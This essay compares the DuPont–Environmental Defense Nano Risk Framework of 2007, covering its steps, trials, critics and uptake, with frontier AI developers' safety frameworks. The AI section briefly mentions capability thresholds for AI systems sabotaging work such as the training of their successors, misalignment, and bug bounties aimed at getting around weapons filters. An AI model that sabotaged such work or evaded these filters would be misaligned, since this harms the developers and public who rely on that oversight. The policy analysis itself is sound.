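# The DuPont–Environmental Defense Nano Risk Framework as a Precedent for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

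## What the Nano Risk Framework asked companies to do

The Nano Risk Framework is a voluntary procedure for finding and managing the risks of engineered nanomaterials. The chemical company DuPont and the US advocacy group Environmental Defense (the Environmental Defense Fund from 2008) published it on 21 June 2007. In about 100 pages, it sets out six steps for a company to follow, from early laboratory work on a material through to its sale and disposal. It is an example of soft law, which covers codes, standards and voluntary programmes that set expectations but are not legally enforceable. Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers describe how they will assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models, also began as soft law.

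### Why the risks were hard to judge

An engineered nanomaterial is a material manufactured to have novel properties, with particles that measure about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or less in at least one dimension. At this scale, a familiar substance can have different surface chemistry, reactivity or electrical conductivity, and in the mid-2000s manufacturers hoped to use these changes in cleaner energy, water treatment and lighter materials. But a substance that behaves differently in a product may also behave differently in a lung or a river, so toxicologists could not assume that what they knew about the bulk material still applied.

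In 2005, Environmental Defense scientists described the problem in *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers did not yet know which properties of a nanomaterial determine how dangerous it is. Many methods for detecting and measuring nanomaterials in workplace air or the human body were at a very early stage. Nearly all toxicity studies had used uncoated particles, and the few that looked at coatings found that they altered toxicity.

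The few available toxicity results raised concern but were too mixed to settle whether the materials were safe. Carbon nanotubes placed in the lungs of rats and mice produced unusual immune lesions within 30 days. Buckyballs, football-shaped carbon molecules, caused oxidative damage in the brains and livers of largemouth bass. But a comment piece in the Taipei Times (2005) pointed out that two studies reporting harm from buckyballs, one in fish and one in human tissue cultures, had used material contaminated with an organic solvent. A later study found no significant toxicity in buckyballs but did find a toxic response to single-walled carbon nanotubes. Other work had described buckyballs as antioxidants about as powerful as vitamin E.

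Regulators offered little help. The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a review before manufacture only for "new" chemicals, and the agency had not said whether a nanoscale version of an existing chemical counted as new. Some producers apparently assumed it did not. Many other rules applied only above a certain mass, a poor measure for particles that can be far more potent per gram than the bulk form. The Issues in Science and Technology article put federal spending on health and environmental research at $8.5 million in fiscal year 2004, out of roughly $1 billion a year for all nanotechnology. Hundreds of products containing nanomaterials were reportedly already on the market.

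### From a newspaper column to a published procedure

The partnership grew out of a Wall Street Journal column on 14 June 2005 by Fred Krupp, president of Environmental Defense, and Chad Holliday, chairman and chief executive of DuPont. *Let's Get Nanotech Right* (Krupp and Holliday, 2005) recalled how chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons in 1928 as a non-toxic replacement for refrigerants that had killed people when they leaked. Decades passed before anyone recognised that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer. To avoid a repeat, Krupp and Holliday wanted businesses to test nanomaterials before using them commercially. They also wanted the government to raise the share of its nanotechnology budget spent on risk research from 4% to about 10%, and to revise regulations written before nanomaterials existed.

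Krupp and Holliday described voluntary standards as "interim standards" for use while regulations were being developed. They expected businesses to want binding rules eventually, because rules would create a level playing field. They also acknowledged a commercial motive, citing liability and market risk. The Issues in Science and Technology article quoted an estimate that asbestos liabilities could reach $200 billion, and it attributed the closure of foreign markets to US growers of genetically modified crops to a failure to address risks early.

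Environmental Defense first became interested in nanotechnology for its uses in energy and environmental protection, and only later learned of the safety concerns, according to *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework* (Goode 2007). The group often worked with companies to solve problems, and it looked for a partner.

The formal partnership began on 1 September 2005. Scott Walsh of Environmental Defense and Terry Medley of DuPont co-led the drafting team, which had expertise in science, engineering, law and business. The partners released a public draft on 26 February 2007, and Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology risk framework by Environmental Defense and DuPont* (2007) announced a comment period ending on 30 March. The reviewers, some invited and some volunteers, included other companies, advocacy groups, government officials and academics. Walsh told Goode that the partners added about 15 pages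 in response. A coalition of unions and public-interest groups rejected the draft in an open letter.

The partners limited the final text to environmental, health and safety risks, leaving out wider questions such as social equity, security and privacy. They also wrote that the procedure was not a substitute for regulation. Linda Fisher, DuPont's chief sustainability officer, repeated this in Environmental Defense's launch release (2007) and said she hoped the framework would help governments draft appropriate rules. The framework was voluntary for the industry, but DuPont had by then made the approach part of its mandatory internal process for new products.

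### The six steps

The method was largely conventional. Walsh and Medley's *A Framework for Responsible Nanotechnology*, a conference paper on the 2007 draft, compared the method to the EPA's way of evaluating new chemicals. The framework was new in how much information the partners wanted about each material, and in what they told companies to do when that information did not exist.

In the first step, the company describes the material and its intended use, drawing on its own records and the published literature. The risk depends on both. For example, a nanotube embedded in a car part would expose different people in different ways than the same nanotube in a spray. The company also looks for similar, better-studied materials that might help fill gaps in its data later.

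The second step is the longest. The company draws up three profiles of the material, covering its properties, its hazards and how people or the environment might be exposed to it. Each profile follows the material from sourcing through production and use to recycling or disposal, and accounts for possible changes along the way, such as particles clumping together during manufacture or losing their coating after the product has gone to landfill.

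Each profile has a base set, a list of the minimum data that the company should address by commercial launch. The properties list includes chemical composition and particle size, shape and surface area. The hazard list includes toxicity to people and aquatic life, and physical dangers such as flammability. Walsh and Medley wanted more data than usual on physical properties, toxicity to wildlife and what happens to a material in the environment. Their reasons were that experience with nanomaterials was limited, nobody could safely extrapolate from a few results, and chemical structure alone did not predict how the materials would behave.

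The base set is a minimum. A list of triggers in Box 1 of the text sets out when the company should consider further testing. How much more it does depends on the stage of development and the type of use, and findings in one profile shape the work on the others. For example, if the exposure profile shows that workers will breathe in the powder, effects on the lungs become a higher priority for investigation. The British site safenano.org, which Goode quotes, welcomed the document but criticized it for relying too heavily on tests in live animals and giving too little weight to laboratory tests on cells.

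In the third step, the company evaluates the nature, size and probability of the risks. It must also address any gaps in its profiles. It can generate the missing data or substitute a reasonable worst-case assumption, such as treating an untested material as highly toxic. It can also use "bridging" information, which means drawing inferences from a better-understood material.

The framework's worst-case assumption gives companies a financial reason to test their materials. In ordinary practice, a missing test result tends to favour the producer, since no one has shown the material to be harmful. Under the framework, a company that has not tested its powder must handle it as though it were dangerous, with enclosures, respirators and restrictions that cost money. A test that shows low toxicity lets the company relax these controls. However, the company itself judges what counts as a "reasonable"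 worst case, and a milder assumption weakens the incentive to test.

Bridging offers weaker protection. Environmental Defense's scientists had written in the Issues in Science and Technology article that extrapolating from existing chemicals was "highly questionable for nanomaterials" because so few hazard data existed, and they had criticised government programmes for relying on it. The Framework nonetheless lets a company do something similar, with the difference that the company must write down which comparison it made and why.

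The fourth step is to weigh ways of managing the risks and recommend a course of action. The options include engineering controls, protective equipment, warnings and changes to the product or process. The Nano Risk Framework does not prescribe a particular control for any finding.

In the fifth step, the company takes its evaluation to a review team, which chooses among five possible decisions, ranging from accepting the project to terminating it. The intermediate options include continuing in a more limited capacity and requesting more information first. The company then records the decision and the reasons for it, acts on it, and sets the conditions for revisiting it.

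The Nano Risk Framework does not set a level of acceptable risk. It specifies which questions companies should answer and how to record the answers, but not which answers should stop a product. Two companies could both follow the procedure correctly, complete the same analysis of the same material, and reach opposite decisions.

The sixth step is to review the material on a schedule, and also whenever the project reaches a development milestone, production grows, the company finds a new use for the material, or new data on hazard or exposure appear. At each review, the company updates its evaluation and checks that its controls are working as it expected. Walsh and Medley intended users to go through the whole cycle repeatedly, with few data and many assumptions in early research, and more data and fewer assumptions by the time of sale.

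### Flexibility in return for openness

The framework lets a company make assumptions, choose its own controls and set its own tolerance for risk, which leaves outsiders little to judge it by. Walsh and Medley acknowledged this, and their answer was that the company should show others what it did in exchange for this discretion.

The framework provides the Output Worksheet, a 14-page template in which the company records its data, the gaps in them, the assumptions it used to fill those gaps, its decisions and its reasons. The worksheet is primarily an internal record, but the company can also draw on it to tell customers, regulators and the public what it knows. Walsh and Medley accepted that a company would share little at the research stage, when it had little to share. They wrote that by launch, outsiders should have a reasonable understanding of the product's potential risks and how the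 company would manage them.

Several qualifications weaken the company's side of the exchange. The company may withhold confidential business information. It shares "appropriate" information with "relevant" stakeholders, and in practice it decides what those words cover. Independent third-party review of its work is optional. Environmental Defense's scientists had asked for more in 2005. Their article in Issues in Science and Technology proposed corporate "standards of care", recognisably the idea behind the Framework, under which companies would publicly disclose the assumptions, processes and results of their risk assessments. The Framework kept nearly all of that proposal's flexibility but added exceptions to the disclosure.

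### DuPont's three trials

DuPont tested the procedure on three materials while the Framework was still being drafted, and published the completed worksheets. The Environmental Law Institute's *Nanotechnology Deskbook*, a reference volume for lawyers, reprints all three alongside the Framework. The worksheets are useful evidence of how the steps worked in practice, but they come from a very large company that co-wrote the procedure.

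The partners published how much time and money each trial took, but cautioned readers against treating the figures as typical. The projects were at different stages of development, and DuPont had a different position in the supply chain for each. Medley said in the Environmental Defense release that the projects "required different resources" and had varying outcomes.

The most advanced of the three was DuPont Light Stabilizer 210, a titanium dioxide powder that protects plastics from sun damage. The assessment took about 125 hours and $170,000 and gave DuPont a full hazard and exposure profile before launch. The review team approved the product, and AZoOptics' *Nanoscale Titanium Dioxide Particles Help Protect Plastics from Sun Damage* reported that it would go on sale in November 2007. The cost was not unusual for chemical testing. The Issues in Science and Technology article put the cost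 of basic screening data for a conventional chemical at about $250,000, and of the tests for registering a pesticide at up to $10 million.

This was the only trial that ended in a product on the market, but it was an easy test of a procedure for nanomaterials. DuPont was the world's largest manufacturer of titanium dioxide and already knew the substance well. Most of the powder also fell outside the Framework's own definition of nanoscale. According to the launch release, a significant fraction of the particles exceeded 100 nanometres, and a product inventory kept by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies gives the nanosized share as 10–20%.

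Carbon nanotubes were a harder subject, given the lesions in rats and mice. DuPont was doing basic research on mixing them into plastics to improve strength and conductivity, and had no product close to sale. This assessment took 80 hours and cost only $5,000. The low cost makes sense because a company at that stage can rely on assumptions where it would later need tests. DuPont assumed the nanotubes were highly hazardous and had its laboratory staff handle them accordingly. It also listed questions to answer before any application moved towards commercial development. As the partners intended, the worst-case assumption allowed research to continue without anyone claiming that the material was safe.

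The third material was nano-sized zero-valent iron, tiny particles of metallic iron that DuPont was considering for cleaning up polluted groundwater. Karn, Kuiken and Otto (2009), in *Nanotechnology and in Situ Remediation*, explain that contractors can inject the particles straight into the ground, where they break down chlorinated solvents and other pollutants. In one field study, the particles removed 99% of a common solvent within days. The conventional method, pumping the water out and treating it at the surface, cost an average of $9.4 million a site.

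The iron's high reactivity makes it effective but also awkward to handle. A gram of the particles can have a surface area of 20 to 40 square metres, compared with less than one for granular iron, and may be 10 to 1,000 times as reactive. DuPont's assessment took only about 40 hours and identified a previously unnoticed fire hazard. It also raised the question of where the particles would go in the ground. Two years later, the answer was still unsettled. Karn and colleagues cite evidence that the particles can travel more than 20 metres with the groundwater, but also report that in practice the materials then in use did not move far from the injection point.

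DuPont decided not to use the iron until someone could answer these questions. Of the three trials, this is the best evidence that the procedure could change a company's mind, and the work took one person a week. The evidence would be stronger if DuPont had withdrawn an established product, but it was still evaluating the idea. The decision also did not bind anyone else. In 2009, Karn and colleagues collected information on 45 sites using nanomaterials for clean-up, which they described as a representative portion of the projects under way. Nano-sized iron was the most widely used material, and they still considered its potential risks poorly understood.

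## The dispute over the Framework, and what became of it

DuPont, Environmental Defense and their critics all wanted governments to regulate nanomaterials. They disagreed about what companies should do in the meantime and who should write the first draft of the rules.

### The case for acting first

Supporters argued that companies could act before regulators were ready. *Deliberation on the risks of nanoscale materials* (Krabbenborg, 2020), which draws on interviews with members of both project teams, describes governments of the period as reluctant to change chemical law without firmer proof that it was inadequate. Regulators also had no agreed definition of nanotechnology. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) adds that an agency would struggle to show that nanotechnology as such posed an unacceptable risk, because the term covers so many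 different materials. A company avoids this problem because it knows which material it is making, and it can give its workers respirators even if it only suspects a risk.

DuPont also thought that waiting had hurt it before. Linda Fisher blamed the poor reception of genetically modified crops partly on too little contact between industry and advocacy groups.

Supporters also argued that a tested procedure could inform later law. The partners' goals included a practical model for government policy, and Malloy, in *Soft Law and Nanotechnology*, calls this use of soft law a "test drive". US environmental rules often base binding standards on an industry's best existing practice, so some firms have to develop that practice first. Malloy points out that a few firms are enough, since they only have to show that the practice is feasible and effective. On this argument, low uptake alone would not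 make the Framework a failure.

Malloy also expects outside norms to help a company's safety staff, who compete with other departments for money and attention and can cite the norms as an authority. He adds that their colleagues can discount the norms because the company doesn't have to follow them.

A former employee of the chemical company Evonik/Degussa told Krabbenborg that many colleagues found the Framework obvious because it restated what any firm should submit when registering a new chemical. But he also said that nobody had written such a detailed guide in the 30 years since the Toxic Substances Control Act.

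### The open letter

On 12 April 2007, two weeks after the comment period closed, 20 organisations rejected the draft outright in *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (Civil Society-Labor Coalition, 2007). The signatories included the AFL-CIO (the main US trade union federation), the United Steelworkers, Greenpeace, the Natural Resources Defense Council and three branches of Friends of the Earth.

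The signatories made three main arguments. They said that companies had often used voluntary schemes to delay or weaken regulation, and that industry and its allies were taking over a process that belonged to the public. They also warned that if they took part, even as sceptics, the partners could use their participation to legitimise the Framework as a "starting point or ending point" for policy. This last argument challenged what supporters valued about the Framework, that it gave governments a model to build on.

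The signatories gave no examples of earlier schemes that had caused delay, and they did not criticise any particular step of the procedure. The law-firm blog Technology Law Source, which had praised the draft, complained that the letter contained no substantive criticism or suggestions, and that the unions in particular had missed a chance to explain which hazards worried their members.

This is a fair description of the letter, but the signatories believed that commenting on the Framework lent it legitimacy, so a list of improvements would have defeated the letter's purpose. The former Evonik/Degussa employee shared this reservation. He said some companies had wanted to join the deliberations but were not invited, and that commenting afterwards felt like legitimising the document.

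The critics had their own proposals. That year, a coalition led by the International Center for Technology Assessment, one of the signatories, called for a separate regulatory regime for nanomaterials. Friends of the Earth wanted to stop companies from marketing further nanotechnology products until more safety studies were done, as Chen (2007) reported in *Nanotech Critics Warn Against Industry Self-Regulation*. Its spokesman, Erich Pica, told Chen that the issue was "much bigger and broader" than a framework negotiated between one company and one environmental group.

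The partners' process gives some support to the complaint about public participation. According to Krabbenborg, DuPont gave Environmental Defense staff access to its laboratories under a non-disclosure agreement, which kept everyone else out of the early discussions. The partners then sought confidential comments from selected companies, advocacy groups, unions and regulators, and opened the draft to the public only towards the end.

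Environmental Defense paid its own expenses so nobody could accuse DuPont of buying its support. But one of its vice presidents told Krabbenborg that the group could not use the project to object to how DuPont tested other chemicals. DuPont staff said they would work with more advocacy groups if those groups left "the politics outside". How much exposure workers should accept is, for a union, a political question as well as a scientific one.

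Krabbenborg defends the private phase by arguing that companies need some protection for commercial secrets and that publishing the results let outsiders join the argument later. The second point answers the signatories less well, because they objected to entering a discussion whose terms others had already set.

The letter responded to the draft. The final text says that the Framework is no substitute for regulation, which answers any charge that the partners meant to replace the law. But the signatories also worried about what agencies and legislators would do once a voluntary scheme existed, whatever the partners intended.

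### Narrower criticisms

Other critics accepted the idea of a voluntary procedure but objected to parts of this one. The most common complaint was that it suited large corporations. Many nanotechnology firms were small start-ups with little money and no safety department, and a full base set of data was expensive.

Supporters replied that small firms could share the cost of testing or use reasonable worst-case assumptions in place of missing data. Worst-case assumptions are cheap to use during research, as DuPont's $5,000 nanotube assessment showed. They become less attractive as production grows and the strict controls they require cost more.

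Cost-sharing later proved workable. In March 2010, 12 producers of carbon nanomaterials formed the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon to develop a joint testing programme with the EPA. They did so because the EPA had begun to require a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product. The example supports the reply that cost-sharing is feasible, but it also suggests that firms may need a legal requirement before they organise.

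SAFENANO's objection to the weight given to animal tests was more technical, and Goode reported that the site itself called such points "details". The closest thing to a reply is Walsh and Medley's general case for collecting more data than usual, which supports broad testing but does not settle how much of it should use animals. The EPA later demanded inhalation studies, which laboratories usually run on rats, and this suggests that regulators were not ready to rely on cell tests either.

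A third criticism applies to management systems in general, and Abbott and colleagues extend it to the Framework. Such systems help a company meet its targets but let the company choose them. They also present risk as a technical problem for skilled managers, which can keep larger political responses from being considered. The partners answered complaints about scope by saying that their expertise was in health, safety and the environment, and that others should take up the social questions. They had no comparable answer on targets, because the Framework was designed to let the company decide how much risk was acceptable.

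### Who used it

The Framework drew wide interest, by the partners' own figures. DuPont's 2008 sustainability report counted more than 2,800 downloads in 87 countries between June 2007 and March 2008. Environmental Defense Fund and DuPont (2008) put the total at over 3,000 by July and announced translations into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Abbott and colleagues cite a presentation by DuPont's Terry Medley that reported about 21,000 unique visitors to the website and about 10,000 downloads of the document by March 2011.

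A download shows only that someone wanted to look at the document. The July 2008 release also stated that companies of all sizes were starting to use the Framework, but it gave little evidence, naming only two companies besides DuPont. Nanostellar, a start-up, had announced that it was using the Framework on its nanocatalyst products. General Electric had endorsed and recommended the Framework in a public briefing, which is not the same as using it.

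That leaves Nanostellar as the only documented adopter besides DuPont. Its small size is some evidence against the claim that only a very large company could follow the procedure, but an announcement does not show how thoroughly Nanostellar applied it.

The endorsements were more impressive. Two industry groups, the American Chemistry Council's nanotechnology panel and the NanoBusiness Alliance, welcomed the Framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development called it useful practical input to its own work. In December 2007 the insurance market Lloyd's of London encouraged insurers to ask whether the projects they covered had followed it. This was potentially the most consequential endorsement, because an insurer can charge more or refuse cover.

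More companies may have used the procedure without disclosing it. It had no register of users and no monitoring, and companies could keep their worksheets private. Abbott and colleagues concluded in 2012 that there was little public information about its implementation or practical effects. Its developers had offered openness in return for flexibility, so this lack of information is a poor result even if more companies used the procedure than the record shows.

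The clearest sign of influence beyond the two partners is ISO/TR 13121, a technical report on nanomaterial risk evaluation that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011. Abbott and colleagues, citing a blog post by the risk scientist Andrew Maynard, describe it as "expressly based" on the Framework. They also call it a standard, which overstates its force, because an ISO technical report is informative and contains no requirements that an auditor could certify a company against. ISO therefore made the procedure available internationally and independently of DuPont and Environmental Defense, but left it voluntary.

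### Did it delay binding rules?

The signatories' prediction about delay is harder to test, because governments were running voluntary programmes of their own. The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs introduced a voluntary reporting scheme for engineered nanoscale materials in 2006, hoping to gather the information it needed to design appropriate controls. Malloy calls the results lacklustre but unsurprising, given how much companies have to lose by disclosing possible hazards.

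The US equivalent, the EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, is better documented. The EPA began developing it in 2006, launched it in January 2008 and ended it in December 2009. Companies could join a basic programme, in which they reported data they already had, or an in-depth programme, in which they helped to develop new data. Thirty-one companies joined the basic programme and reported on 132 nanomaterials, but only four joined the in-depth one.

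The EPA had expected far more submissions. It estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the US market. Many of the reports it received lacked hazard or exposure data, and many companies withheld part of their information as confidential. The agency acknowledged it had learned a significant amount but concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

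Abbott and colleagues give several reasons for the shortfall, drawing partly on what industry and government participants said at a 2011 conference. Companies saw little benefit in taking part and feared attracting the attention of regulators, activists and journalists. They did not know how the EPA would use their data. Some were unsure whether their products counted as nanotechnology, and others did not want the label. The EPA also did not know which companies to approach.

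The in-depth programme is the nearest comparison for the Framework, since both asked companies to produce safety data that no law required. Four companies volunteered for the EPA's programme, so it would be surprising if hundreds were completing the Framework's base set in private. The comparison is imperfect because a company afraid of drawing a regulator's attention might be more willing to use a procedure that left the results in its own files.

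On 28 July 2008, less than three weeks after celebrating the Framework's first year with DuPont, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) warned in a release that the EPA's programme risked becoming a "black hole". This counts against any suggestion that working with DuPont had turned EDF into a general advocate of voluntary schemes. EDF had co-written the Framework, and it was now conceding part of what the open letter's signatories had argued, at least about the EPA's version.

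The EPA then turned to its legal powers. Besides the inhalation studies, it adopted a rule in 2011 requiring companies to notify the agency before starting a significant new use of multi-walled carbon nanotubes. It did not issue a general reporting rule until January 2017, seven years after the voluntary programme ended and nearly ten after the Framework appeared. That rule requires companies that make or process certain nanoscale chemicals to report what they already know about production, uses, exposure and hazards.

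Even then, the rule does not require companies to run new tests. It made mandatory roughly what the EPA had requested in its basic programme. The Framework requires more, since a company must address every gap in its data. The 2017 rule contains neither this requirement nor the Framework's six steps.

The chronology is consistent with the signatories' warning, but it does not show that the Framework caused the delay. The British scheme and planning for the American one both began in 2006, before DuPont and Environmental Defense published a draft. There is also no evidence that the EPA held back because the Framework existed.

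The slow pace has other explanations too. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, reviewed nearly 90 papers on nanotechnology governance and attributed much of it to US institutions. Nanomaterials fell under statutes and agency routines that Congress and regulators had built some 40 years earlier for conventional chemicals. Well-organised interests could not agree on how to change these rules and routines, and no crisis forced them to. The lack of definitions and hazard data would also have slowed regulators.

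The letter's broader claim, that voluntary schemes generally delay regulation, is more plausible. The EPA spent about four years designing and running a programme that did not cover most of the market. Malloy interprets the same events more sympathetically. Regulators need political support to extend binding rules into a new field, and may first have to show that voluntary measures do not work. On this view, the failed programme was a step towards the later rules. Both accounts fit the dates, and choosing between them would require knowing whether the EPA could have won support for a mandatory rule in 2007.

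The Framework's effects are easiest to establish inside DuPont, which changed its product process and postponed its work on nano-sized iron. ISO's report and the advice from Lloyd's can also be traced directly to the Framework. It probably did little to speed up or delay US regulation.

### Why so few companies took part

By the early 2010s, legal scholars could compare about a dozen voluntary nanotechnology programmes, and they judged them mostly negatively. Abbott and colleagues reviewed eleven and called the record mixed. Few of the eleven actively promoted implementation, and none had significant monitoring or strong incentives for compliance. *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance through "soft law" approaches* (2013) describes the effects of the international programmes as inconsistent and limited. Marchant (2014), in *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, found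 participation disappointing.

The Framework was one of the better programmes in the group. Abbott and colleagues credit it with detailed steps that managers could apply, whereas the European Union's code of conduct for researchers relied on broad principles. DuPont and Environmental Defense also ran training sessions, while most other sponsors did little or nothing to support implementation. If the Framework still had few documented users, the quality of its procedure was probably not the main obstacle to adoption.

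There is only limited evidence that certification would be an effective remedy, even though a company can show a certificate to its customers and lose it for breaking the rules. CENARIOS, a European scheme for certifying how companies manage nanotechnology risks, showed no public sign of progress after 2008. Malloy cites a meta-analysis of voluntary environmental programmes in other industries, which found that certified programmes achieved greater improvements than self-monitored ones, but that companies in the certified programmes performed only marginally better on average than companies that had joined no programme.

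Marchant proposed using liability and insurance. He thought public concern and the lack of regulation made lawsuits over nanomaterials highly likely. A company that had followed a recognised programme could cite this as evidence that it had acted reasonably, while one that had declined to join would look careless. Insurers could add to the pressure by considering risk management when they set their terms. Lloyd's had already suggested something similar in 2007, with the Framework as the test.

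The proposal gives companies a reason to join that does not depend on goodwill or on an agency acting first. However, the law can also give them a reason not to join. A completed Output Worksheet lists what a company did not know about its material and what it chose to do anyway, which a claimant's lawyer could use against it. Malloy notes that existing incentives may already lead businesses to avoid generating safety information at all. In 2010, another legal scholar, David Dana, proposed countering this by giving companies some protection from liability if they voluntarily tested their products.

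## How its design compares with frontier AI safety frameworks

In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that AI developers publish policies for managing severe risks, and Anthropic released the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them.

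All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for releasing a model, some kind of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer should strengthen its protections. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Eight give conditions for halting development.

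METR compared these policies only with one another. The parallels below with the Nano Risk Framework are inferences from both sets of documents, not findings by METR or the companies.

### The AI frameworks in 2026

Several developers have revised their policies since METR's comparison. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. A model meets the fourth, on automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation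 doubles the pace of AI progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level, which could create a new kind of threat, also needs them during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on legal requirements but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

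Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The company already had "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, automated research and misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update added lower "Tracked Capability Levels", which require assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes critical. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

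Anthropic loosened its main commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

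The same revision added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The goal was to develop an internal method at least as good as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters.

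The research organisation GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not keep. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A company can also do more than it has promised. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. DuPont's decision not to use nano-sized iron was also voluntary, since the Framework allowed that choice but did not require it.

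### What triggers action

The Nano Risk Framework applies to any engineered nanomaterial, even one that looks harmless. The amount of work depends on how close the material is to sale and who will be exposed to it, and no finding requires a particular control. A capability threshold in a frontier AI safety framework works more like a rule that if a model can do a certain thing, the company should have certain protections in place. This gives outsiders something to check, which the Nano Risk Framework mostly does not.

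Thresholds can be hard to apply. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and July 2026, and it acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". In its August risk report, the company estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

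On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this. Acting on an expectation gives the company time to prepare, but it gives outsiders less evidence to examine than a test result would.

Exposure matters in AI too, and Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. The same model poses different risks when it answers customers' questions than when it helps train its successor, much as a nanotube poses different risks in a car part than in a spray.

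The two designs differ more on timing. Under the Framework, developers should have the full base set of data by commercial launch but may use assumptions during research, when a material mainly endangers the people handling it. An AI model can endanger outsiders before anyone sells it, because someone could steal it or the developer could rely on it for sensitive work. This is why OpenAI's Critical level applies during development and why Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that only its own staff use.

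### Acting before the evidence is in

Both designs call for companies to take precautions before they have proof of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons assistance, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. ASL-3 includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model weights.

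DuPont's worst-case assumption about carbon nanotubes had worked in much the same way. In both cases, the company continued its work under stricter controls.

There have been similar cases since. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage. That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

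The Nano Risk Framework applies this principle more broadly. A company must address every gap in the base set, whether or not it suspects a problem. AI developers take precautions against the dangers they have listed, so a model with a dangerous ability they haven't listed might receive no extra safeguards.

The Nano Risk Framework also lets companies relax expensive controls if toxicity tests go well. AI developers have less reason to expect that testing will let them relax theirs. Once a model comes close to a capability threshold, further tests may not show whether it has crossed it, and later models will probably be more capable. Anthropic, for example, plans to maintain or strengthen its ASL-3 protections over time.

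### Records and secrets

AI developers publish much more than the Framework called for. They usually release a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities, the tests they ran, and the safeguards they applied. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its evidence, its safeguards, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a much longer Output Worksheet. Its chapter on misalignment breaks the case for safety into eight claims and lists ways the analysis could be wrong. Unlike the report, a worksheet can stay private if the company chooses.

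An advantage of the worksheet is that every user fills in the same template, whereas AI developers choose their own formats, thresholds and tests. If two companies had published worksheets on the same nanotube, a reader could have compared them line by line. But few companies are known to have used the Framework, so this advantage was mostly theoretical.

Both designs let companies keep information secret, but Anthropic's policy has stricter rules for doing so than the Framework. When Anthropic redacts part of a public risk report, it must disclose the redaction, aims to give a brief reason for it, and must show the complete report to at least 200 employees. When METR reviewed the August report, Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

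AI developers also have a reason for secrecy that rarely applied to nanomaterials, because some details could help someone build a weapon or steal a model. Outsiders cannot easily tell when a company is using this reason to protect its commercial position. For the November threshold decision, Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, so readers could not assess the basis for the decision themselves. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

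### Who decides, and who writes the rules

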